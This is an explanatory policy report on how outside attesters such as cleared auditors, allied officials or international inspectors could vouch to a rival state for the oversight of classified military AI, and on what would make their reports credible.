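# Who could vouch for the oversight of classified military AI, and why an adversary might believe them

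## What would an outsider have to vouch for?

Oversight of military AI means the rules, reviews, tests, approvals and records a state uses to control its armed forces' AI. Much of that AI runs on classified networks, and most of the evidence about who controls it is also secret. So when a state says that people are in charge, a rival government can see very little of the proof.

One possible remedy is an attester, a person or body that inspects something others are not allowed to see and reports a conclusion about it. The inspected state is the government under examination, and the adversary is the rival whom the report should convince. If the attester finds that the oversight matches what the inspected state declared, it issues a clean report. No government has publicly let an attester examine the oversight of its military AI.

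Three kinds of outsider could try to vouch for the oversight. A private auditor with a security clearance (government permission to see classified information) could examine the files, but the government could withdraw the clearance. An allied government could send its own officials, who may already handle some of the inspected state's secrets but can pass them on only with that state's consent. International inspectors would probably see the least, because the host would cover or remove sensitive items (managed access) or let a device examine the secret data and release only an agreed answer such as yes or no (an information barrier).

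### What there is to inspect

Most of the public detail concerns the United States, where the Pentagon calls its approach "Responsible AI". According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, the department adopted ethical principles in 2020 and a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a central office, writes the guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. An attester would therefore have to visit many organizations, each with its own files.

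Weapons that can act with some autonomy fall under a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, reissued as DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Breaking Defense (2023), a program under the directive needs one review before formal development and another before fielding, and the deputy secretary of defense may waive either or both for urgent military need. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ranks above all these policies. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to government, the memorandum calls for rigorous testing throughout and leaves commanders responsible at every level.

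The US military already uses these systems in combat. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through the Maven Smart System targeting platform, to draw up and rank about 1,000 targets within 24 hours of the start of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The Pentagon has since agreed with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

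Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the parties to nuclear arms agreements verified them unilaterally, by means such as satellites. Satellites are less useful for checking the oversight of military AI, because they can photograph a missile silo but not the work of a review board. They can reveal roughly how large a data center is, but not what it is used for, since the same general-purpose chips can plan supply convoys and rank targets. Spies and hackers sometimes learn more, but Harack and colleagues doubt that states can base an agreement on spying and hacking, because security practices change, one side may learn more than the other, and a government that discovers a violation may keep quiet to protect its source.

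A rival can read many of the rules, including Directive 3000.09, which anyone can download, but has no list of the systems those rules are supposed to govern. Federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, so GAO had no inventory from it when it reviewed the others.

### Four claims in one declaration

Suppose a state declares that every AI system it uses in targeting has passed a review board, and that a person approves each strike. The declaration sounds like one claim and contains four:

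1. The rule exists.
2. The state followed it in the records that the attester examined.
3. Those records cover every system and every strike.
4. The state will still follow the rule after the inspectors leave.

Showing that a rule exists requires its text and proof that the text is in force. An adversary sometimes needs no attester for this. Within three weeks of NSPM-11, a research center at China's Fudan University had published an analysis of it, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). But a state that had waived both reviews of a weapon under Directive 3000.09 could still truthfully say that it had complied with the directive. Kane and Chaudhry also describe a Barrier Removal Board, created in January 2026, that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. An adversary would therefore learn little from an attester who confirmed the rule without asking for the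 list of waivers.

An attester with access could use ordinary audit methods to check whether the state followed the rule in a given set of records. The evidence would be board minutes, test reports and strike logs, plus interviews with the people who signed them. If 5 percent of logged strikes lacked a valid approval, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, provided the attester, not the host, draws the sample. The records could still be forged, and interviews are a weak defense against that. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can keep inspectors away from staff who saw a violation, or employ only loyal people.

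The sampling arithmetic also assumes that the log is complete, meaning that no unrecorded system exists. That is much harder to show than the existence of a system. Even with perfect records of 40 systems, an adversary could not rule out a forty-first. Harack and colleagues argue that a state can display its laws and even its enforcement of them, but would have great difficulty showing that it was not also taking hidden actions that overrode them.

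Even honest states have trouble listing all their military AI systems. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department's components had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, and that the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). An attester cannot check a state's records against a complete list if the state doesn't have one. The count also depends on definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means. The phrase "AI system used in targeting" is hardly more precise. It may or may not cover a program that sharpens drone video or one that ranks intelligence reports before an analyst reads them, so the inspected state could leave out both without lying.

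Harack and colleagues describe partial answers from inspectors in other fields. These inspectors start from what the state has declared, search separately for omissions, and account for some input that exists in a known and finite amount. For AI the obvious input is computing power. The more of it the state can tie to declared work, the less remains for anything hidden. This works better for large data centers than for weapons, because a small model on board a drone needs little hardware. Munitions might be a better input to track for the strike half of the declaration. If every missile that left a depot matches an approved strike in the log, few unlogged strikes can have happened. But the match wouldn't show which AI system had proposed the target.

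Records made before the inspectors leave cannot prove what happens afterward. Harack and colleagues say that pure declarations of intent cannot be verified, and recent American history shows why an adversary would discount them. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) explains that the June 2026 memorandum rescinded and replaced rules President Biden had issued in October 2024. Those rules had lasted about 20 months. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the Pentagon would soon update its main policy on autonomous weapons as well.

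The organizations also change. The Pentagon placed its central AI office under a different official in August 2025, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December 2026 on plans for a new command. These changes need not involve bad faith, but they mean that a clean report describes the oversight only up to a certain date. An attester could usefully report how hard the rule is to change, since a memorandum can be revoked with a signature but only a legislature can repeal a statute. Return visits would help more, though the adversary would still be judging the state's incentives, with the report as one piece of evidence.

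### Vouching for a process and vouching for a model

The example declaration is about process, meaning what people did: the board met, it had the test results, and an officer with the proper authority approved the strike. An adversary may care more about behavior, meaning how the model responds to a camouflaged truck or a crowded road. Records and interviews can support a report on process, but a report on behavior requires access to the model, realistic test data and people able to run the tests. Good process doesn't guarantee good behavior, and good behavior doesn't require good process. A model may pass every review and then fail in terrain nobody tested, and a model no board saw may work well.

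Reports on behavior also go out of date faster than reports on process. Kane and Chaudhry contrast the narrow systems the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and keep changing. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of release. The version an attester tested could be replaced before the report reached the adversary. The claim that each new version goes before the board would still hold after an update, which is a reason to expect attesters to begin with process.

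A process report is weak evidence for the second half of the declaration, that a person approves each strike. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Several teams presumably worked in parallel, and a target on a list is not yet a strike, so we can't infer from this rate how long any officer spent. But a log of a thousand approvals would look the same whether the officers had weighed each case or accepted whatever appeared on the screen. Kane and Chaudhry worry about the latter, because these models produce articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates, that make people inclined to defer. An attester vouching for human judgment would have to ask how long approvals took and how often officers refused.

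Whichever kind of report the adversary wants, an attester can confirm only oversight that exists. GAO's October audit found that the Pentagon office responsible for Responsible AI had filled just three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported this result. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). An attester would be looking in that same environment. Evidence on behavior also depends on staff, and GAO has separately warned about reductions at the office that oversees operational testing of weapons. The defense secretary ordered that office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 in 2025, and staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense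 News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

### What the proof gives away

If the inspected state has good oversight and wants to be believed, it could in principle open everything. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why it will not. The paper argues that the fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look. But inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Any deal therefore has to provide enough transparency to catch cheating and enough security that the inspecting side does not gain too large a military advantage.

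Coe and Vaynman build this into a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side represents the temptation to cheat. A period of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth G more to the cheater than having no deal. The left-hand side represents what cheating puts at risk. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. The cheater loses its reward if the arming succeeds and becomes visible, or if it fails and the other side detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future. Inspections raise τ, which makes a deal easier to sustain, but they can also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war and worsen the host's. If this effect is steep enough, no level of inspection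 satisfies both sides.

The model fits AI oversight imperfectly, in ways that make the problem harder. Coe and Vaynman assume that successful arming becomes known at once. But a state that quietly stopped sending its targeting systems to the review board would gain speed and might never be found out, so deterrence would depend entirely on τ, the chance of detection. The model also leaves out false alarms, though a missing signature in a strike log could be either a violation or a clerical error.

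The two authors draw their evidence from history. They conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which states could count by espionage. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Almost none of AI oversight is visible from outside, so checking it would require the kind of access that Iraq and Britain resisted giving.

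A review board exists to record where a system fails, including the decoys that fool it, the weather that blinds it, and the conditions under which officers should ignore it. The more honest the review, the more its file would help an enemy. Harack and colleagues observe that a check that revealed only compliance would avoid the trade-off, and they are fairly hopeful about building such checks for data centers within about five years. For agreements that regulate AI-enabled weapons, they rate verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Those ratings concern detailed rules on how the weapons behave. A report on the review process might be easier for the host to allow, since a board's attendance list and signatures reveal less than its findings.

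The four claims also differ in how much the inspected state must give up to prove them. It gives up almost nothing by showing that the rule exists. Sharing a sample of records exposes some weaknesses, but the state can negotiate over what to black out. It gives up the most to prove completeness, because an attester must look for undeclared systems in places the state has not invited anyone to see, and a munitions ledger that ruled out unlogged strikes would reveal to an enemy how many missiles were left.

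## What makes a report about secrets believable to an adversary?

Suppose the inspected state has let an attester in, and the attester has issued a clean report. The adversary can't see the files behind the report, but it can ask how likely the attester would have been to issue the same report if the state had been cheating. If the same report was just as likely in that case, the adversary learns nothing from it about whether the state cheated.

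### The test in numbers

Suppose the adversary initially thinks the state is as likely to be cheating as complying. If a lenient attester inspected 100 states that comply and 100 that cheat, it might report "clean" for 95 of the complying states and 80 of the cheating ones. Only 95 of its 175 clean reports would be true, so a clean report should raise the adversary's belief in compliance from 50% to only about 54%. If a strict attester also cleared 95 of the complying states but only 20 of the cheating ones, 95 of its 115 clean reports would be true, and the adversary's belief would rise to about 83%.

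By Bayes' theorem, a clean report multiplies the odds of compliance by the ratio of the two rates, which is about 1.2 for the lenient attester and 4.75 for the strict one. A rival government may well start by putting the chance of compliance below 50%. If it starts at 10%, a clean report from the strict attester raises that only to about 35%. To raise it to 90%, the attester would have to clear only about one cheating state in 85.

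Nuclear inspectors plan their work with the same two quantities, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed numerical goals for both in 1977, as provisional guidelines rather than requirements. In those terms, the strict attester has an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

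Nobody has such figures for the oversight of military AI, so the adversary has to guess them from what it knows about the attester. A strict attester does the inspected state little good if the adversary thinks it is lenient.

### Two reports from one set of files

A state might compensate for a doubtful attester by inviting a second. Two strict attesters working independently would both clear a cheating state only 4% of the time (20% of 20%), and two clean reports would raise belief from 50% to about 96%. But if both attesters read the same files supplied by the state, forgeries good enough to fool one will probably fool the other.

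Two attesters who rely on the same files provide less evidence than two who each gather their own. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on evidence about AI consciousness, recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on one wire report would give him slightly more evidence than the second copy, but less than two that had each done their own reporting. Similarly, one attester may spot a wrong date that the other overlooked, but neither can spot what the state left out of their shared files.

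A formula from reliability engineering puts a number on the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI systems that audit other AI systems, but it works equally well for people reading files. Let γ be the chance that some shared cause, such as a good forgery, deceives every auditor at once. Let q be the chance that an auditor misses the violation for reasons of its own. Then the chance that k auditors all miss it is

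γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Suppose forgery accounts for most of the strict attester's 20% failure rate, so that γ is 15% and q is about 6%. Two attesters will then both clear a cheating state about 15.3% of the time. Two clean reports raise belief to about 86%, barely more than the 83% from one. Inviting more attesters never lowers the joint failure rate below 15%. An attester who went to the depots and counted missiles would add more assurance than ten extra readers of the same files.

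Attesters who examine separate evidence may still make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Attesters with similar training might likewise overlook the same tricks.

### When talk is free

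So far this report has taken the attester's leniency as a given number. Economists and political scientists have studied where it might come from by asking what a well-informed party would gain from lying. They call a message cheap talk if the listener cannot check it and the sender loses nothing by sending it. The founding model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that when the two parties' interests differ, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

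For example, suppose an official knows what share of a country's strikes had a full review and wants an adversary to believe a figure 10 points higher. The adversary at first thinks every figure from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the official gave exact figures, the adversary would learn to subtract 10 points, the official would then add 20, and the figures would soon convey nothing. The most the official can credibly convey is whether the share is above or below 30%. The adversary would estimate 65% if told it is above and 15% if told it is below. When the true share is exactly 30%, the official wants the adversary to believe 40%, which is equally far from both estimates, so the official has no reason to prefer either message. An official who wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more could credibly convey nothing.

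Two parties can be fully honest with each other if their interests are identical, but if their interests are completely opposed, their messages carry no information, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains. Rival states usually fall somewhere in between. Neither wants a faulty targeting system to start a war, but each would like the other to overestimate the quality of its oversight. A government's own assurances about its military AI are therefore close to cheap talk.

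An attester's report need not be cheap talk, in which a sender can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a continuum and, at the other, communication in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. An attester that inspects files and questions staff belongs somewhere in the middle. It can learn things the state did not volunteer, and a later leak might expose a false report. But the adversary sees only the attester's conclusion, and has little reason to treat it differently from the state's own word unless the attester would suffer for reporting falsely.

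### Whose side should the messenger be on?

It seems natural to look for someone neutral. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that neutrality can make a messenger less believable. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent word to Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. This was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and the Russians warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take a ground attack seriously. Russia was known to favor Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. (Kydd acknowledges that others doubt the invasion threat mattered.)

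In Kydd's model, one country holds part of a disputed prize and does not know whether its rival would fight for more. A mediator has imperfect information about this and may or may not report it honestly. In Kydd's example, the country starts with 60% of the prize. It will try to keep 50% if the mediator persuades it that the rival is probably unwilling to fight, and about 42% if persuaded that the rival is probably willing.

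Now suppose the hint is that the rival is unwilling to fight. By Kydd's formulas, an honest report leaves a 20% chance of war, because the hint may be wrong and the smaller concession may not satisfy the rival. A lie cuts the chance to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore lie, and the listener, who can work this out, will ignore its report. To be believable, the mediator must also want the listener to keep more of the prize. With the numbers in this example, it must want this at least 78% as strongly as the listener does.

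An attester faces a similar temptation. A clean report may preserve an agreement, so an organization devoted to preventing war has a motive to issue one whatever it finds. An adversary would more readily believe a clean report from a friend of its own. Kydd also mentions an older argument by Randall Calvert that advice is highly informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias. If the lenient attester in the earlier example reported a violation, belief in compliance should drop from 50% to 20%, whereas a clean report raises it by only four points.

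Several of Kydd's assumptions fit an attester badly. His mediator speaks once and loses nothing if caught lying. It also reports on how willing a rival is to fight, whereas an attester reports on whether a state can be trusted. Kydd took up the question of trust in *The Honest Broker* (2005) and reached a different answer. When a mediator vouches for each side to the other in a single round, favoring either side ruins its credibility. The believable mediator would rather see no cooperation than see either side exploit the other. In the published version, Kydd (2006) adds that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome limited bias.

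A mediator that wants only cooperation is not credible in either model. An adversary should therefore prefer an attester that would rather let an agreement collapse than let the inspected state cheat. Whether the attester must also favor the adversary probably depends on whether it vouches for one state or for both.

Fear of exposure can also keep a neutral party honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic mediators risk more by deceiving because their countries' media are more likely to uncover it. That protection is weaker when the evidence is classified, because a journalist who suspects a false report cannot check the files.

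Kydd also assumes that the mediator has its own information. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, drop that assumption and study a mediator who knows only what the two sides say. Each side has the same reasons to mislead the mediator as to mislead its opponent. They prove that, in a broad class of bargaining games, such a mediator, whatever its biases, can achieve nothing the two sides could not achieve by talking directly. In their analysis of disputes from 1937 to 1985, mediators without an independent source of information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They extend the argument to international institutions that rely on states' reports about themselves.

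Fey and Ramsay's proof concerns private facts, such as a government's resolve, that no outsider can look up. An inspector can check board minutes and strike logs against other records and with the people who signed them. An attester who only summarizes a folder from the ministry is a messenger, and the proof gives an adversary good reason to ignore the summary. Even a thorough inspector can collect only promises about whether the state will keep its rules after the visit, so on that question it is mostly a messenger too.

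### What changed when Gujarat's auditors stopped working for the polluters

The theories predict that an attester's situation will shape what it reports. The best measurement of this comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

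Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
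- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they found.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, measuring a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more.

The team also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. The plants then polluted less, mainly the dirtiest ones, which had most to fear from a regulator that could cut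 off their electricity.

We can apply the test to these figures. Auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that broke a limit under the old system, compared with about 14% under the new one. If we assume that they never flagged a compliant reading, a pass would have raised someone's belief that a reading was compliant from 50% to about 61% under the old system and 88% under the new.

Duflo and colleagues point out several limits of the experiment. They introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison was not randomized. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks, for example, do little if a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor its next client. False reports also continued, though at a lower rate, and the back-checkers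 might eventually have started colluding with auditors. The regulator was convinced anyway, and since 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned the state's environmental auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom.

Gujarat's regulator, backed by a court, had authority over both the plants and the auditors. It could impose an auditor on a plant and strike a dishonest auditor off the list. No one has that authority over two rival governments, so each of the Gujarat rules would need the inspected state's consent.

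The back-checks would be even harder to copy. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney again, but re-checking a classified strike log would require the same secret access the first attester had, and the adversary would then have to trust the second checker too. The researchers could also calculate error rates because they had thousands of readings, but attesters of military AI might complete only a handful of inspections in a decade, too few for anyone to learn how lenient the attesters are.

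The motives differ as well. Gujarat's auditors mostly stood to gain or lose fees. A cleared auditor may also be loyal to the state under inspection, and may face prison for revealing what it saw. The pollution regulator was not looking for ways to attack the plants, so they had less to fear from an accurate report than a state would. Still, the same firms reported differently when their circumstances changed, and that finding seems to carry over. An adversary can learn something about an attester's likely leniency from its circumstances, even if it knows nothing about the attester's character.

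### Five questions about any attester

The theory and the trial suggest five questions an adversary should ask to judge how often the attester would clear a cheating state.

1. Who picks it? If the inspected state chooses from ten candidates, the adversary should assume it chose the most lenient. A random draw from a list that both sides had approved would remove much of that suspicion.

2. Who pays it? The fee should not depend on the finding, but that alone is not enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes standards for auditing AI companies, warns that an auditor may still think future work or continued access depends on a favorable result. Critics raised a similar worry about Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the US government that reviewed its use of bank-transfer records from the SWIFT network.

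3. Who can silence it? Suppose the state can block a report but not alter it. If only bad findings ever led to silence, silence would be as damning as a bad report, and belief in compliance would fall from 50% to about 6% with the strict attester. But if half of all inspections also ended in silence for innocent reasons, such as a real danger to secrets, it would fall only to about 37%. A cheating state would then have a respectable excuse. The power to edit reports is worse, since it lets the state turn a bad finding into a clean one.

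4. What can it see? Access has to include evidence that the state did not select. It also has to let the attester check that the records are complete, which Ghanem and Al-Bander treat as a separate matter from whether anyone has tampered with them.

5. What does it lose by a false report? The loss depends on the penalty and on the chance that someone finds out, which secrecy reduces. False alarms must cost the attester something too. One that suffered only for missing a violation would be tempted to report violations everywhere, and no honest state would invite it.

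A good answer to one question may not make up for a bad answer to another. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence by its lowest score, so an auditor with excellent evidence but no freedom from the client still gets a poor grade. That rule suits the power to edit, because a state that can rewrite the report can change or remove any of the attester's findings. It looks too strict for pay, because an adversary might reasonably believe an attester on the inspected state's payroll if the adversary had picked the attester, the attester had drawn its own samples, and a false report would ruin it.

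## What can a security-cleared private auditor see and say?

A private firm whose staff hold security clearances could read files that no foreign inspector is likely to see. But the government being audited would control the firm's access to every file. The American rules are public and detailed enough to show how that control works.

### How a firm gets in

A firm needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a clearance and cannot apply on its own, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A firm known for strict audits might therefore never find a sponsor.

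The government then examines the firm, which must be organized under US law, be located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct and not be under too much foreign influence. Under the definition in eCFR, a firm is under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its decisions in ways that could expose secrets or harm its classified work, whether through ownership, a contract or a say in who sits on the board. Under another passage in eCFR, such a firm stays ineligible until it has put protective measures in place.

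The foreign-influence rule could block the reform that worked in Gujarat, where someone other than the polluter chose and paid the auditor. If a rival government chose and paid the auditing firm, the US government could decide that the firm was under foreign influence and deny it access to classified information.

Each individual auditor also needs a favorable decision from the government, a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know" the information. Non-citizens can get access only in rare cases, and even then not to Top Secret or intelligence information. The firm must request as few clearances as it can and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff, so it would struggle to send extra people at short notice.

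The need-to-know test probably gives the state more control than any other step. The firm may give its staff only the access essential to the tasks in its contract, and the government writes the contract. If the contract covers the review records of 40 declared systems, the auditor has no need to know about a forty-first. For the most closely held programs, a separate authority decides who gets access, whatever clearance they already hold. An auditor could therefore do honest and careful work without learning that a program existed.

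The secrecy agreement and publication rules limit what the auditor can say. An old government briefing, hosted on The Black Vault, a website that collects released documents, describes the agreement as a contract never to disclose classified information to an unauthorized person. Contractors also need government clearance before they publish anything about a classified contract, even unclassified facts. Officials are supposed to use that review to protect secrets rather than reputations. But if they cut a damaging sentence, the auditor cannot show it to outsiders to ask whether the cut was fair.

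The government can also withdraw access. When it suspends or revokes an employee's clearance, the firm must end that person's access immediately. It can also invalidate the firm's own clearance, which bars the firm from new classified contracts and lets it finish existing ones only if the agency agrees. The grounds for revoking a firm's clearance concern security and do not include an unwelcome finding. However, the government may also end a clearance because the firm no longer needs access, and it can remove that need by not renewing the contract.

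### Why a state might choose one anyway

The best argument for a cleared auditor is that it eases the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described, in which an inspector who confirms compliance may also learn how to attack. If the auditor is a domestic firm, the rival government never sees the files. The auditor's staff are almost all citizens who could go to prison for passing secrets abroad. The inspected state can therefore show them the decoys that fool its targeting model, and perhaps the model itself, at much less risk than showing a foreign official. Some risk remains, because cleared staff can still leak: Edward Snowden, who took a huge cache of files from the National Security Agency in 2013, was a contractor's cleared employee.

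Deep access is useful only to people who can interpret what they find. The Pentagon's Responsible AI office is short of staff, and a private firm can hire faster and pay more. *Frontier AI Auditing* envisions auditors who interview staff and examine a model's internals, how the company trained it and allocates computing power, and the records of the company's safety decisions. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict secrecy agreement, much as the clearance system already works.

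A private firm also has other clients to lose, unlike an official who vouches for his own government. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its audits of the energy company Enron.

Professional liability would be weaker in classified work, though. Andersen collapsed because Enron went bankrupt and investigators, investors and reporters could examine what had gone wrong. If an auditor wrongly approved a secret review process, few people could discover the mistake. Anyone who sued would also face the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep sensitive evidence out of court. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. For classified work, that body would also need clearances from the inspected state.

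### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and reports mainly on a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for advanced AI |
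| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An adversary would want AAL-4, because its main worry is that the inspected state is deceiving the auditor. At the two levels auditors can now reach, a clean report still depends partly on the good faith of the audited organization. An insurer may accept that, since it can assume that most companies don't forge their safety records, but a rival government has less reason to assume the same of an enemy's defense ministry.

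The levels describe audits of AI companies. The paper also recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with especially strong ones for fields such as defense. From such an audit, a reader could learn whether the supplier tested its model and guarded it against theft, but little about whether a military review board met or an officer weighed a strike.

Two of the paper's conditions would be hard to meet in classified work. One is that auditors be free of political influence, but a cleared firm can work only as long as the government lets it. The other is that findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding, which can happen within days or weeks. That would help an adversary only if someone told it that the military had changed the model, and the change might be secret.

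### What the Pentagon's accountants have reported

Private firms with security clearances already audit the US military's accounts every year, including those of secret agencies, and some of the results are public. These audits cover finances, and their readers are Congress and the American public, but they are the closest working example of what a cleared auditor of military AI would do.

A 1990 law makes each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with legal independence, responsible for the audit. For fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), private firms carried out 26 audits of parts of the Pentagon, which reported $4.65 trillion in assets. The inspector general combined the results and, for the eighth year in a row, issued a disclaimer of opinion on the whole department, meaning that the evidence was too poor to support an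 opinion. *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances* (Stone, 2026) reported another failure this November.

The inspector general reports in the Department of War's *Financial Section* (2025) that private firms had refused to give an opinion on the accounts of 11 bodies, including the main accounts of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Together the 11 bodies held at least 43% of the department's assets. The department had also left a worldwide pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter out of its accounts, and its data were so poor that the inspector general could not estimate the size of the error.

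So cleared auditors can deliver bad news about the military that gives them access, and the public can read it. Their opinions also vary across the department. Of the 21 unclassified bodies that received opinions for 2025, 11 got clean ones, one got a qualified opinion (clean except for a specific problem) and nine got disclaimers, according to the inspector general's plain-language guide to the results, *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (DoW OIG, 2026).

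An adversary should take these failures seriously because they hurt the government that chose the auditors. The failures are weaker evidence that the same firms would catch deliberate cheating, because the firms mostly found records that were missing or did not match, and a department trying to deceive them would have supplied matching records. The Congressional Research Service notes that auditors examine only a sample of transactions and cannot rule out fraud.

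The accounts also show how hard it is to prove that a list is complete. One recurring problem, according to the DoW inspector general's web page *DoW Financial Statement Audit*, is that the department cannot produce a full list of the transactions behind its totals. Physical counts help with equipment, and Navy audits found $4.3 billion in equipment and supplies that nobody had been tracking. Auditors cannot count AI models by walking through a warehouse, and the Pentagon's own tally of its AI uses is probably too low. A rigorous firm asked to vouch for the oversight of all military AI would probably have to issue a disclaimer the first time, even if it found no violations.

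The Pentagon's failed financial audits become public partly because Congress requires them and inspectors general must post their reports online. The Pentagon could not quietly drop the audits after the third or fourth failure. But an enemy gains little from learning that the Army's books are a mess. A government might fight harder to suppress a failed audit of targeting AI, because it might expose a weakness in battle or end an agreement.

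Pressure for a clean result is growing in financial auditing as well. Congress has told the department to obtain a clean opinion by the end of 2028, and the secretary has indicated that anything less is unacceptable. From fiscal year 2027, the inspector general will hire a private firm to do the department-wide audit and will oversee its work. The many earlier refusals would make a clean opinion easier to believe, but the deadline would still be a reason to doubt it.

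### What leaks out of the secret agencies

Outsiders learn less about the intelligence agencies. US law requires six of them, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, to have their finances audited each year by internal or outside accountants. The results go to Congress's intelligence committees, as PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3108* explains.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's public notice about its 2025 audit, DIA OIG's *Independent Auditor's Report on the Defense Intelligence Agency Financial Statements* (2025), is a single paragraph. It states that an accounting firm did the work and that there is a final report dated November 14, but it omits the result. Five weeks later the Pentagon's inspector general named the agency among the 11 bodies with disclaimers, so a reader would have been right to take the omission as a bad sign.

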